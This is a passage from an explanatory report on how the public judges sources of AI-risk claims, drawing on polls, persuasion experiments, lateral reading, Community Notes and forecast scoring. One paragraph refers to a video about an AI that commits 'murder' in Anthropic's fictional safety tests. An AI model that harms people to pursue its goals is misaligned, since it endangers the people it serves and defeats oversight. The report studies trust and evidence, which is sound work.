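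These surveys provide little evidence about trust in AI company employees, whose warnings have had much attention. Bryson Gillette's results group engineers with executives. A survey about public health suggests that people may distinguish between an organization's staff and its leaders. SSRS (2026) describes a poll of 1,650 American adults, held between 3 and 17 February 2026, in which people had significantly more confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies to provide trustworthy information than in the agencies' leaders. Government scientists don't own shares in their employer, though, so people may not trust AI researchers more than executives in the same way.

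### How people see AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). The paper used surveys from 2023 to 2025 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania.

The centre's measure uses 13 questions, grouped into five factors: whether people consider scientists credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct mistakes, and beneficial to the country and people like themselves. AI scientists came last, according to ScienceBlog, mainly because many people think AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences. Someone can therefore think AI scientists know their subject and still rate them poorly for carelessness.

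This result seems to conflict with the polls in which scientists came first, but those polls compared scientists with politicians and executives. They also asked about "independent" scientists or researchers at universities, while "AI scientists" may make people think of employees at OpenAI or Google. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found that academic experts see less risk in AI than the public does, so people who follow university researchers may end up less worried.

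### Party, age and country

Republicans and Democrats see similar danger in AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults online between 7 and 16 October 2025 and asked how risky AI would be for society. On a five-point scale, 47 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose one of the top two answers. The tables put both parties at about 76 per cent on perceived benefits, so the ten-point party gap that the summary appears to show is probably a copying error.

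The parties disagree about whom to trust on AI. The shares of people who tell Pew they have little or no confidence on the subject have changed a great deal since August 2024.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

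Joe Biden was president during the 2024 survey and Donald Trump during the 2026 one, and people probably answered the question about government partly according to who was running it. The partisan gap on that question reversed and shrank slightly, from 16 points to 13, while the gap on companies grew from one point to 12. Some Democrats may have come to associate technology executives with Trump, but Pew's figures don't show why people changed their minds.

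Opinions about regulation changed less in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March with one of 1,320 in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77 to 80 per cent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 per cent among Republicans. The gap between the parties stayed about the same, but the surveys were only four months apart, and the second ended before Coxon's resignation in September. Dror Walter, who led the study of AI scientists, said that AI had not become a political issue in the United States, "at least not yet". That still fairly describes perceived risk, but confidence in AI companies now follows party lines.

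Younger people are more concerned about AI's risk to society, but older people are more likely to distrust AI itself. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the top two answers for the risk to society, compared with 44 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 48 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over don't trust AI at all, about twice the figure for Millennials. A younger person may trust a chatbot with a recipe and still worry about AI's effect on jobs.

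Americans also have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 31 per cent trust it to do so responsibly, the lowest figure for any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, and the highest was Singapore's 81 per cent. A message that asks people to rely on government regulation may therefore work better in Singapore than in the United States. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. *Understanding support for AI regulation*, by Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), analyses a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023 and finds that there too, support for legal requirements depends strongly on which parties people favour.

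### Trust, perceived risk and support for rules

People who distrust AI companies tend to see more danger in AI and want stricter rules. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) examined this link in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk by asking how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction". They measured trust in companies with questions such as whether the creators of language models put safety before profits. They also asked about support for slowing AI down and banning some of its most advanced forms.

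The researchers used regression, a method that estimates how two answers are related among people who are alike in the other respects measured. Perceived risk had the strongest link with support for a slowdown. People who scored 1.6 points higher on risk were about three-quarters of a point more supportive, on a seven-point scale. People who scored 1.8 points higher on trust in companies were about a fifth of a point less supportive. (Each step is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary.)

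According to the abstract, people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when researchers compare people who trust companies and AI equally. In the unadjusted answers, people who said they trusted governments were *less* likely to want a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 and 1 are perfect relationships and 0 is none). People who trusted governments usually trusted companies as well (a correlation of 0.68), and people who trust companies see less need to restrain them.

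These findings don't show whether distrust of AI companies leads people to see AI as dangerous, or the other way round. A person who already distrusts OpenAI may conclude that its products are dangerous. Another may read an argument about extinction and then lose trust in anyone building the technology. A third may be wary of both large organisations and new machines, without either opinion causing the other. All three would give the same answers in a one-time survey, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causes with their data. In an experiment, researchers could show randomly chosen people a true story about a company that hid a safety failure and see whether their estimate of the danger rises.

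### Influencers and chatbots

Scientists are the most trusted sources, but most people rarely hear from them directly. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people's main sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators.

For *America's News Influencers* (2024), Pew surveyed 10,658 American adults in July and August 2024 about people with large social media followings who post about current events. Twenty-one per cent regularly got news from these influencers, including 37 per cent of those under 30. About two-thirds of these regular users said the influencers helped them understand events better. In another Pew survey that autumn, 52 per cent of adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from social media, close to the 56 per cent who had at least some trust in national news organisations.

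People who don't follow influencers may think much worse of them than their followers do. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* drew on surveys in 48 countries and territories in early 2025. Forty-seven per cent of respondents called online influencers a major source of false or misleading information, the same share as for national politicians. These questions covered news in general, so the answers don't show how much viewers trust a creator such as Drew Spartz on AI.

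The Reuters Institute found that 7 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news each week, and Pew's February 2026 survey found that 13 per cent of American adults used them for news at all. But 60 per cent told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people get AI-written answers without choosing to use a chatbot.

People say they don't trust AI answers much. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 26 per cent agreed at least somewhat that generative AI can tell true from false. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that only 20 per cent of 1,036 American adults, surveyed between 29 July and 10 August 2026, found it easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate. When Morning Consult asked people to choose between AI and another source, they preferred even Congress to AI, by 45 per cent to 24. Yet about a quarter of the people in that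 poll had acted on an AI answer in the previous week without checking it elsewhere, so what people say about trust is a poor guide to what they rely on.

Some survey results favor AI over other sources. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports on a 70-country survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that wants the public to have more say over AI. AI may have compared well in some countries because their governments are unpopular. Chatbots have another problem as sources on AI risk, because ChatGPT, for example, is made by one of the companies in the dispute.

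### What makes a speaker believable

Surveys record whom people say they trust, but experiments can show which cues change their minds. In one of the best-known tests of expertise and trustworthiness, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, an article about atomic submarines was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The net share of students who moved towards the article's position was 23 per cent with the trusted sources and 7 per cent with the distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had gone, probably because students remembered the claim but no longer connected it with the source. The same could happen to a reader who remembers a claim about AI but has forgotten which account posted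 it.

Shared identity can affect whom people consider an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the credentials of fictional scientists and each scientist's position on a disputed subject such as climate change. People were much more likely to call a scientist an expert when the scientist's position was common among people who shared their values. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), students judged a welfare proposal mainly by which party supported it, but they didn't think the party had influenced them.

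This caution about outsiders is widespread. In a survey of 28 countries, Edelman (2026) found that 70 per cent of people were hesitant or unwilling to trust someone with different values, facts and sources, approaches to society's problems or background. DiResta (2026), in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, considers the distrust of people who rely on different sources to be the new element. But 74 per cent of the hesitant or unwilling group still trusted scientists, compared with 48 per cent each for chief executives and journalists, according to Edelman's January report. That question wasn't about AI, and Edelman sells companies advice on how to win trust.

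People also look for self-interest in a speaker. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) had students read a political speech against a company that was polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when the speaker's background or audience had led students to expect the opposite view. Students gave the speech less weight when they could explain it by the speaker's loyalties or a wish to please the audience.

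Speaking against one's own interest can make up for a bad reputation. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) attributed arguments about the powers of the courts to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Adam Berinsky found a similar effect in politics in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017). According to a false rumour, President Obama's health reform would set up panels to decide which patients should die. A denial worked best when it came from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform.

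### When insiders warn about their own companies

These results suggest people will find an AI employee's warning about their own company more credible than the same words from a campaigner. The employee may lose a salary, shares and future job offers, while the campaigner is doing what supporters expect. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving early, so people who took his resignation as a sign of sincerity were using a cue that has made speakers more credible in experiments.

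Critics answer that such a warning serves the company's interest, because it advertises the product's power and may help the leading companies shape the rules. The warnings can also bring attention. CARMA, a media-monitoring company, reports that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, became much more visible after the company backed up its public message with action. It also found that chief executives made up almost half of the people quoted or featured in AI coverage, although they were among the least trusted sources.

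Some invented numbers show how much depends on this dispute. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the danger is large or small, and that insiders know which. If it is large, 6 insiders in 10 will warn the public. If it is small and a warning would be costly, only 1 in 10 will. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance of a large danger at

6 ÷ (6 + 1) = 86 per cent

If warnings are also good publicity, perhaps 5 insiders in 10 would give one even when the danger is small. The chance then falls to

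6 ÷ (6 + 5) = 55 per cent

The second warning is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against the danger. The critics' argument is therefore a reason to ignore the warning and look for other evidence, but not to feel reassured. The example also assumes that insiders can tell how large the danger is, which nobody has shown for extinction.

The publicity argument fits some speakers better than others. A chief executive who warns about AI while raising money to build it keeps whatever the publicity brings in. An employee who resigns gives up most of that benefit, though Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. Former employees can also gain fame or a job at a campaign group. Current employees such as Evan Hubinger are in between, because they keep their pay and shares but risk their employer's displeasure.

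How credible a warning seems also depends on what listeners believe about the company. Someone who expects AI companies to hide dangers will see a warning as an admission against the company's interests, but someone who expects them to exaggerate their products will see it as advertising. In the experiments on courts, pollution and health care, the speakers' interests were clearer. To test the cue on AI, researchers could show participants the same warning from a current employee, a former employee, a chief executive or a professor, and tell half the participants how the speaker might profit from it.

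## How readers can check a source, and how well the methods work

The cues that make a speaker persuasive can mislead. A person who resigns in protest may be sincere but wrong, and someone who votes as the listener does may know nothing about neural networks. Philosophers have asked which cues listeners should use. Teachers and platforms have developed methods based on similar ideas, and researchers have tested some of these methods.

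### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Novices can't compare the experts' claims with their own knowledge, because they don't have enough of it. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence they might use instead:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
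- what other experts think of their competence, including any degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can't check most of the technical statements in an expert's argument, so arguments are of limited help in judging sources. A novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered, which may mean the first knows more. But fast, smooth answers can also come from practice. Nate Soares, for example, had a reply to every objection at Harvard, but he has made the same case for years.

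Credentials show that examiners thought someone had mastered a field's methods. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can train a model, but universities don't test whether people can predict human extinction.

A source's interests are often the easiest thing to look up. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because any colleague a novice asks for a second opinion will share it. He mentions researchers who exaggerate their findings to outsiders to attract funding. AI companies need investors and safety groups need donors, so both have this temptation.

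Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can use them because some claims become easy to check with time. Only someone who knows astronomy can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. This method works for claims about next year's AI models but not for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to check one that came true.

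### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman shows how counting experts, seemingly the simplest of the five methods, can fail. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman measures how much a follower's agreement supports a claim by how much more likely the follower would be to agree if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false. Xenia runs a newsletter and would publish the claim with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Once she has published it, the odds are four to one that it is true, or 80 per cent. Yusuf reposts everything Xenia publishes. To include his support, a reader multiplies her ratio by his:

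(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (1 ÷ 1) = 4

The chance stays at 80 per cent, and ten thousand people like Yusuf would not change it. The same is true if Yusuf reposts only 40 per cent of Xenia's claims, with no regard to which are true, because his ratio is then 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1.

Zoe reads Xenia's sources before she reposts anything. She passes on 90 per cent of Xenia's true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones, so her ratio is 3. Her repost raises the odds that a claim is true to twelve to one, a probability of 92 per cent. Zoe's support counts because she might have noticed if the claim were false. A few people like Zoe can therefore outweigh a large group like Yusuf. Goldman would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

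Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know her record rely on her, a stranger has more reason to rely on her too.

This example shows when Coady is right. Suppose a reader thinks Xenia is equally likely to be an expert, who is right nine times in ten, or to be guessing, and so right half the time. On her word alone, a claim is 70 per cent likely to be true. Yusuf knows her earlier work, and has an 80 per cent chance of following her if she is an expert and a 20 per cent chance if she is guessing. Once he follows her, he repeats everything she publishes. His support raises the likelihood that the claim is true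 to 82 per cent, even though he has never checked a claim.

Goldman's arithmetic still works here, since Yusuf's support is now more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. How much a crowd of followers counts as evidence depends on how they chose whom to follow. Many people on X probably follow accounts they already agree with. They also have no record of past successes on extinction to choose by, so the weather forecaster is a poor comparison.

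The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. If he checked it first, or at least considered whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement makes the answer more credible. If he copied it blindly, Lackey accepts that his agreement adds nothing, but she thinks this is because he is being irrational, since he would have copied anybody.

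Barnett answers that even the opinions of perfectly rational people can add nothing. In Barnett's example, Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people all use another method, based on its walk. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and everyone applies them without error. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions have all applied one method. Barnett's test is whether an onlooker who had heard one of the millions could have predicted what the rest would say. If the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty, the other opinions add nothing.

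If a hundred safety advocates all rely on the same argument about self-improving systems, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations would be. The same is true of a hundred economists who all expect slow change because electricity spread slowly. Their agreement is still some evidence, because people make mistakes and weigh arguments differently.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether rating rival experts will reliably lead novices to better judgements. That pessimism may be justified for extinction forecasts, but many disputes about AI concern who paid for a message or what a paper reported, which readers can look up.

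### Lateral reading and SIFT

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about its author and claims. It works because an organisation controls what appears on its own website. Education Week (2023) gives the example of ILSI, a research group backed by the food industry. The group's site omits that Mars, the maker of M&M's, left because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", and that Coca-Cola left in 2021. Someone who searches for the group elsewhere can find both facts quickly.

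In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. In one task, the participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. Many of the others stayed on the College's site, which looked professional and listed references.

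Leaving the page was not enough by itself. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students searched elsewhere but forgot to put quotation marks around exact phrases or clicked on the first result. The fact-checkers looked through the list of results before choosing one. Because the study included only ten fact-checkers, all professionals, it can show that the method works for skilled people but not how well it works for everyone else.

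Mike Caulfield, an American specialist in online literacy, turned the fact-checkers' habits into four steps known as SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Someone who came across Drew Spartz's video about an AI that commits "murder" could follow these steps in a few minutes. They would stop before sharing it, search for Spartz and find that he makes videos about AI safety, learn from news coverage of the research that the tests were fictional, and see in Anthropic's paper that nobody died.

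Schoolchildren can learn lateral reading. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which teachers in Lincoln, Nebraska, gave pupils six one-hour lessons over three months. These pupils improved significantly more than pupils in ordinary classes. One of the researchers writes in Civil Beat (2025) that the taught pupils nearly doubled their performance. However, a pupil who doubles a low score may still get most answers wrong.

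The preprint describes the trial as a matched comparison, while Stanford Graduate School of Education calls it a randomised experiment. Without random assignment, keener teachers could explain part of the gain. Another weakness is that the research team tested lessons from a curriculum its own group had developed.

A Canadian programme gave similar lessons to 2,278 pupils. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues found in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* that pupils liked some of these strategies before the course but rarely used them, and that the course increased their use. The researchers tested 994 of the pupils again later, but a good score on a later test shows only that pupils can still check a source when a teacher asks them to, and nobody knows how many do it unprompted on their phones at home.

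In a larger experiment, Folco Panizza and colleagues (2022) showed 5,387 adults posts about science in a simulated social media feed. Some saw a pop-up that advised them to read laterally, and some could earn money for correct answers. Both groups checked more. The money improved accuracy overall, but the pop-up helped only when people didn't already know the source. Lateral reading may therefore help someone who has never heard of Build American AI more than someone who already has an opinion of OpenAI.

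Searching online can also mislead readers. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge recent news articles, including false ones, and told some participants to search online first. In one of their five experiments, those who searched were about 19 per cent more likely to believe a false article. Many had searched for the article's own headline or web address, which tended to bring up other unreliable sites that repeated it. Similarly, a reader who searches for "doomer cult" will find mostly people who use that phrase. It is better to search for an organisation's name with "funding" or "donors".

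Another danger is that people who learn to suspect every site will reject the good ones too. The Reuters Institute (2026) uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the view that no source of knowledge deserves trust. A proper test of these lessons therefore has to include reliable sites and mark pupils wrong for rejecting them.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes is a feature of X that lets volunteers write short corrections to posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X does not simply publish the notes with the highest averages, because a large group of like-minded people could then attach its opinions to any post. It uses a model that predicts how each volunteer will rate each note:

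predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is the overall average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's slant. When fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. In the basic version of the system, X shows a note when iₙ reaches about 0.4.

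The program receives no information about anyone's politics. It looks for values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the ratings, but it also penalizes large values, more heavily for iₙ than for fₙ. It therefore keeps iₙ small when viewpoint can explain why people liked a note.

In an invented example, μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. The table leaves out the penalty to keep the sums simple.

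| Note | Raters at +1 who called it helpful | Raters at −1 who called it helpful | Average | fₙ | iₙ | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| B | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.42 | Yes |

The two notes have almost the same average rating, but viewpoint explains every rating of note A, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 is 0. That leaves nothing for iₙ to explain, and adding another thousand supporters at +1 wouldn't help. Note B passes because people who usually disagree with each other found it helpful. In Barnett's terms, X gives weight to agreement that was hard to predict.

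The single scale of viewpoints is a weakness in disputes about AI. In the United States, the scale mostly separates left from right, but both parties include safety advocates and people who oppose them. The program could therefore treat a note that flattered safety advocates in both parties as one that people with opposing views agreed on.

### What the notes achieve

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) had medical reviewers check 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are well researched, though, and people writing notes about AI companies' claims have less published evidence to draw on.

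Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't. After a note was attached, a post got 46 per cent fewer reposts than it would have without one. Over a post's whole lifespan, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most reposts happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) studied the launch of the system and found no evidence that it reduced overall engagement with misleading posts. They also attributed this to notes appearing too late.

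The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which studies information among Latino communities, reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of the 1.76 million notes people had proposed since 2021 never appeared. For those that did, the average wait fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. Most views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post came within a day, so a note that took 14 days would have appeared too late for most readers.

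Some of the missing notes were bad. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. For 74 per cent of them, X had not shown the note to all users. The group chose which posts to study, so the figure doesn't describe X as a whole, but it does show how requiring agreement can hold back a correct note on a divisive subject.

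The system works less well for forecasts than for facts. A note could correct the blogger who shortened the deadline in Evan Hubinger's estimate, because it could link to the original post, which both safety advocates and accelerationists could check. No document settles whether the chance of extinction is above 10 per cent, so raters would probably vote for the note that matched their opinion. The model would attribute those votes to viewpoint and show no note. The lack of a note under a forecast therefore doesn't mean that volunteers checked it and found it sound.

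### Asking Grok and other chatbots

People on X who don't want to wait for a note can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and get a public answer within about a minute. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) studied about 1.7 million requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, to check posts on X. When both chatbots checked the same post, they gave the same verdict only a little over half the time. In about one case in seven, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

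The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 posts. Grok agreed with them 55 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent agreement among the professionals themselves. Grok was therefore somewhat worse than a professional, but much faster. In an experiment with about 1,600 Americans, chatbots' verdicts moved people's beliefs towards the truth. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok.

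In an earlier experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024), fact-checks by ChatGPT didn't make people better on average at telling true news headlines from false ones. The fact-checks correctly identified most of the false headlines but were often inconclusive about true ones. People believed true headlines less when the fact-check wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was inconclusive.

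Chatbots also have trouble with the tracing step of SIFT. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the original articles. More than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figure is probably out of date. A reader can avoid the problem by asking the chatbot for a link and opening it.

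A chatbot's maker may also have an interest in the answer. In July 2025, users found that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. Musk competes with both companies that Coxon accused, and Johnston lists him among the industry leaders who endorsed "pacing" advanced AI that September. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same conflict of interest when people ask ChatGPT or Claude how dangerous AI is. Comparing chatbots from rival companies helps only partly on such questions, because they learned from much of the same text and their agreement may be no more independent than that of Barnett's millions.

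### One set of checks for two opposed articles

Two articles about the aftermath of Coxon's post make nearly opposite accusations. In the newsletter Amuse on X, Alexander Muse argues that a network of funded advocates spread the warning. In Model Republic, Tyler Johnston argues that people with ties to the AI industry drove the backlash against it. The same four checks apply to both.

*Who publishes it?* For years the Amuse account on X didn't name its owner. Czopek (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, identified him as a business consultant in Dallas by following pseudonyms, an old blog and a digital artwork listed on his LinkedIn page. The account calls itself conservative and wrote in October 2024 that it was working to get Donald Trump elected. The owner, Muse, now signs his articles. Johnston also signs his, and his work for the Midas Project means he isn't neutral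 either.

*Who pays for it?* Czopek found that Muse charged $50 a year for a newsletter subscription and $4 a month for extra material on X. The newsletter had 72,000 subscribers, but Czopek could not establish how many paid. X also shares revenue with people whose posts go viral, which rewards Muse for attention whether or not he is right.

The Midas Project depends on donors, so readers should ask who they are, just as Muse asks about Encode AI's donors. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI demanded information on the group's funding. Johnston denied that Musk was a donor, but that doesn't establish who the donors are. American charities have to publish their tax returns but can usually leave out donors' names, so the grant lists of large foundations are a better place to look. Muse used this method on the groups he criticises.

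*What have others found about its accuracy?* Czopek reports that Amuse regularly shared falsehoods, including a claim that Michigan had more registered voters than eligible citizens. AFP and Snopes had also corrected some of its posts. Some of its graphics look like news reports but include the words "accuracy confidence: low" in tiny print. PolitiFact published this 18 months before the Coxon article, and most of the errors were about elections and immigration. These errors are a good reason to check Muse's figures about AI grants, but they don't show that the figures are wrong.

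Outsiders have examined some of Model Republic's other investigations. Leading the Future, for example, partly confirmed Model Republic's report about AI programs posing as reporters. An admission from an opponent is stronger evidence than praise from an ally, but this one supports a single article and is little evidence of how carefully Johnston sorted posts for another. A lack of known corrections would not prove that Model Republic is reliable, because fact-checkers tend to choose targets with large audiences. Amuse had more than 600,000 followers on X when PolitiFact examined it.

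*Which claims can readers confirm in primary records?* Both articles contain many checkable facts, but the records settle less than either author's argument needs.

| Claim | Author | Where to check | What the record can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 | Amuse on X | Anthropic's announcement | Whether he influenced anyone's posts |
| A fund linked to Tallinn recommended $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute | Amuse on X | The fund's list of grants | A link to Peter Wildeford, who works for the AI Policy Network |
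| The Wall Street Journal published at 7.46 pm and Coxon posted at 8.04 pm | Amuse on X | The times on the article and the post | Who arranged the interview |
| The White House reposted an attack on effective altruism | Johnston | The White House's account on X | Whether anyone coordinated it with the industry |
| Nine lines of attack became more common after 8 September | Johnston | The 10,000 posts, with the search terms and the list of accounts | Whether the writers worked together |

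The last claim is the hardest to confirm because another researcher would need Johnston's data to repeat his count, whereas anyone can look up a timestamp. He used AI tools to help find the accounts, so it would also be useful to know how often a person reading the same posts would have made the same choices.

Each author also claims more than his evidence supports. Muse calls Hubinger an "executive" and treats Hubinger's personal estimate as possibly Anthropic's because the company has not disavowed it. He also agrees, without citing any document, with a guess that management can't disavow Hubinger because many employees share his view. Johnston writes that some tabloid articles "look as if they may have been planted", but he supports this no better than Muse supports his suspicion about advocates who reacted quickly. Johnston also advertises signs of an industry push in his subtitle but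 mentions the people who posted heavily without industry ties only further down.

Muse admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and that Coxon's fellowship and scholarship fit an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism. A reader who saw only a summary of either article would probably miss these concessions, even though they limit the accusations more than anything the other side has written.

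Because Amuse has a poor record, readers should open its sources before repeating its numbers. Model Republic has earned somewhat more trust as an investigator of hidden links, but its claim of a "concerted" campaign is no better supported than Muse's. To support their claims, both authors would need messages, contracts or payments that connect the people they accuse.

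## How researchers compare the camps: forecasts, track records and expert surveys

Researchers compare how well the camps understand AI by scoring predictions, surveying people who work on AI, and asking forecasters who disagree to work through their differences. Public records can show who paid for a message, but they don't measure this understanding.

### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, researchers need a probability, a deadline and an event that everyone will recognise if it happens. A common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

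score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Researchers average a source's scores over many questions, and a lower average is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In this invented example, a cautious source and a confident one answer the same five questions.

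| Question | Did it happen? | Cautious forecast | Score | Confident forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a named exam by December | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| A company releases its next model by June | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| Congress passes an AI law this year | No | 20% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| A company's revenue doubles this year | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
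| A household robot goes on sale this year | No | 80% | 0.64 | 99% | 0.9801 |
| **Average** | | | **0.16** | | **0.196** |

Both sources favored the correct outcome on four of the five questions, but the confident one did worse because its single miss hurt its score so much. At these levels of confidence, it would need to be right about nine times in ten to score better than the cautious source. Five questions are also too few to rank any source, since the confident one would have won easily if the robot had gone on sale.

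### Vague claims and selected hits

A claim like "AI will change everything sooner than you think" can't be marked wrong, because nobody can say when it has failed. Elon Musk was a little more specific when he predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades forecasts from several sides, calls his prediction mostly false but hard to evaluate, since AI is far better at some tasks than at others. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted AGI by the end of 2025, and defined it as a program that proves theorems in a particular kind of software as competently as he does. The post marks his forecast as simply false.

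Sources that make precise forecasts are more often visibly wrong than those that make vague ones. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario offers specific hypotheses, which can be useful even when a particular one is unlikely. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11 per cent. A single detail, right or wrong, is therefore a poor basis for judging the whole scenario.

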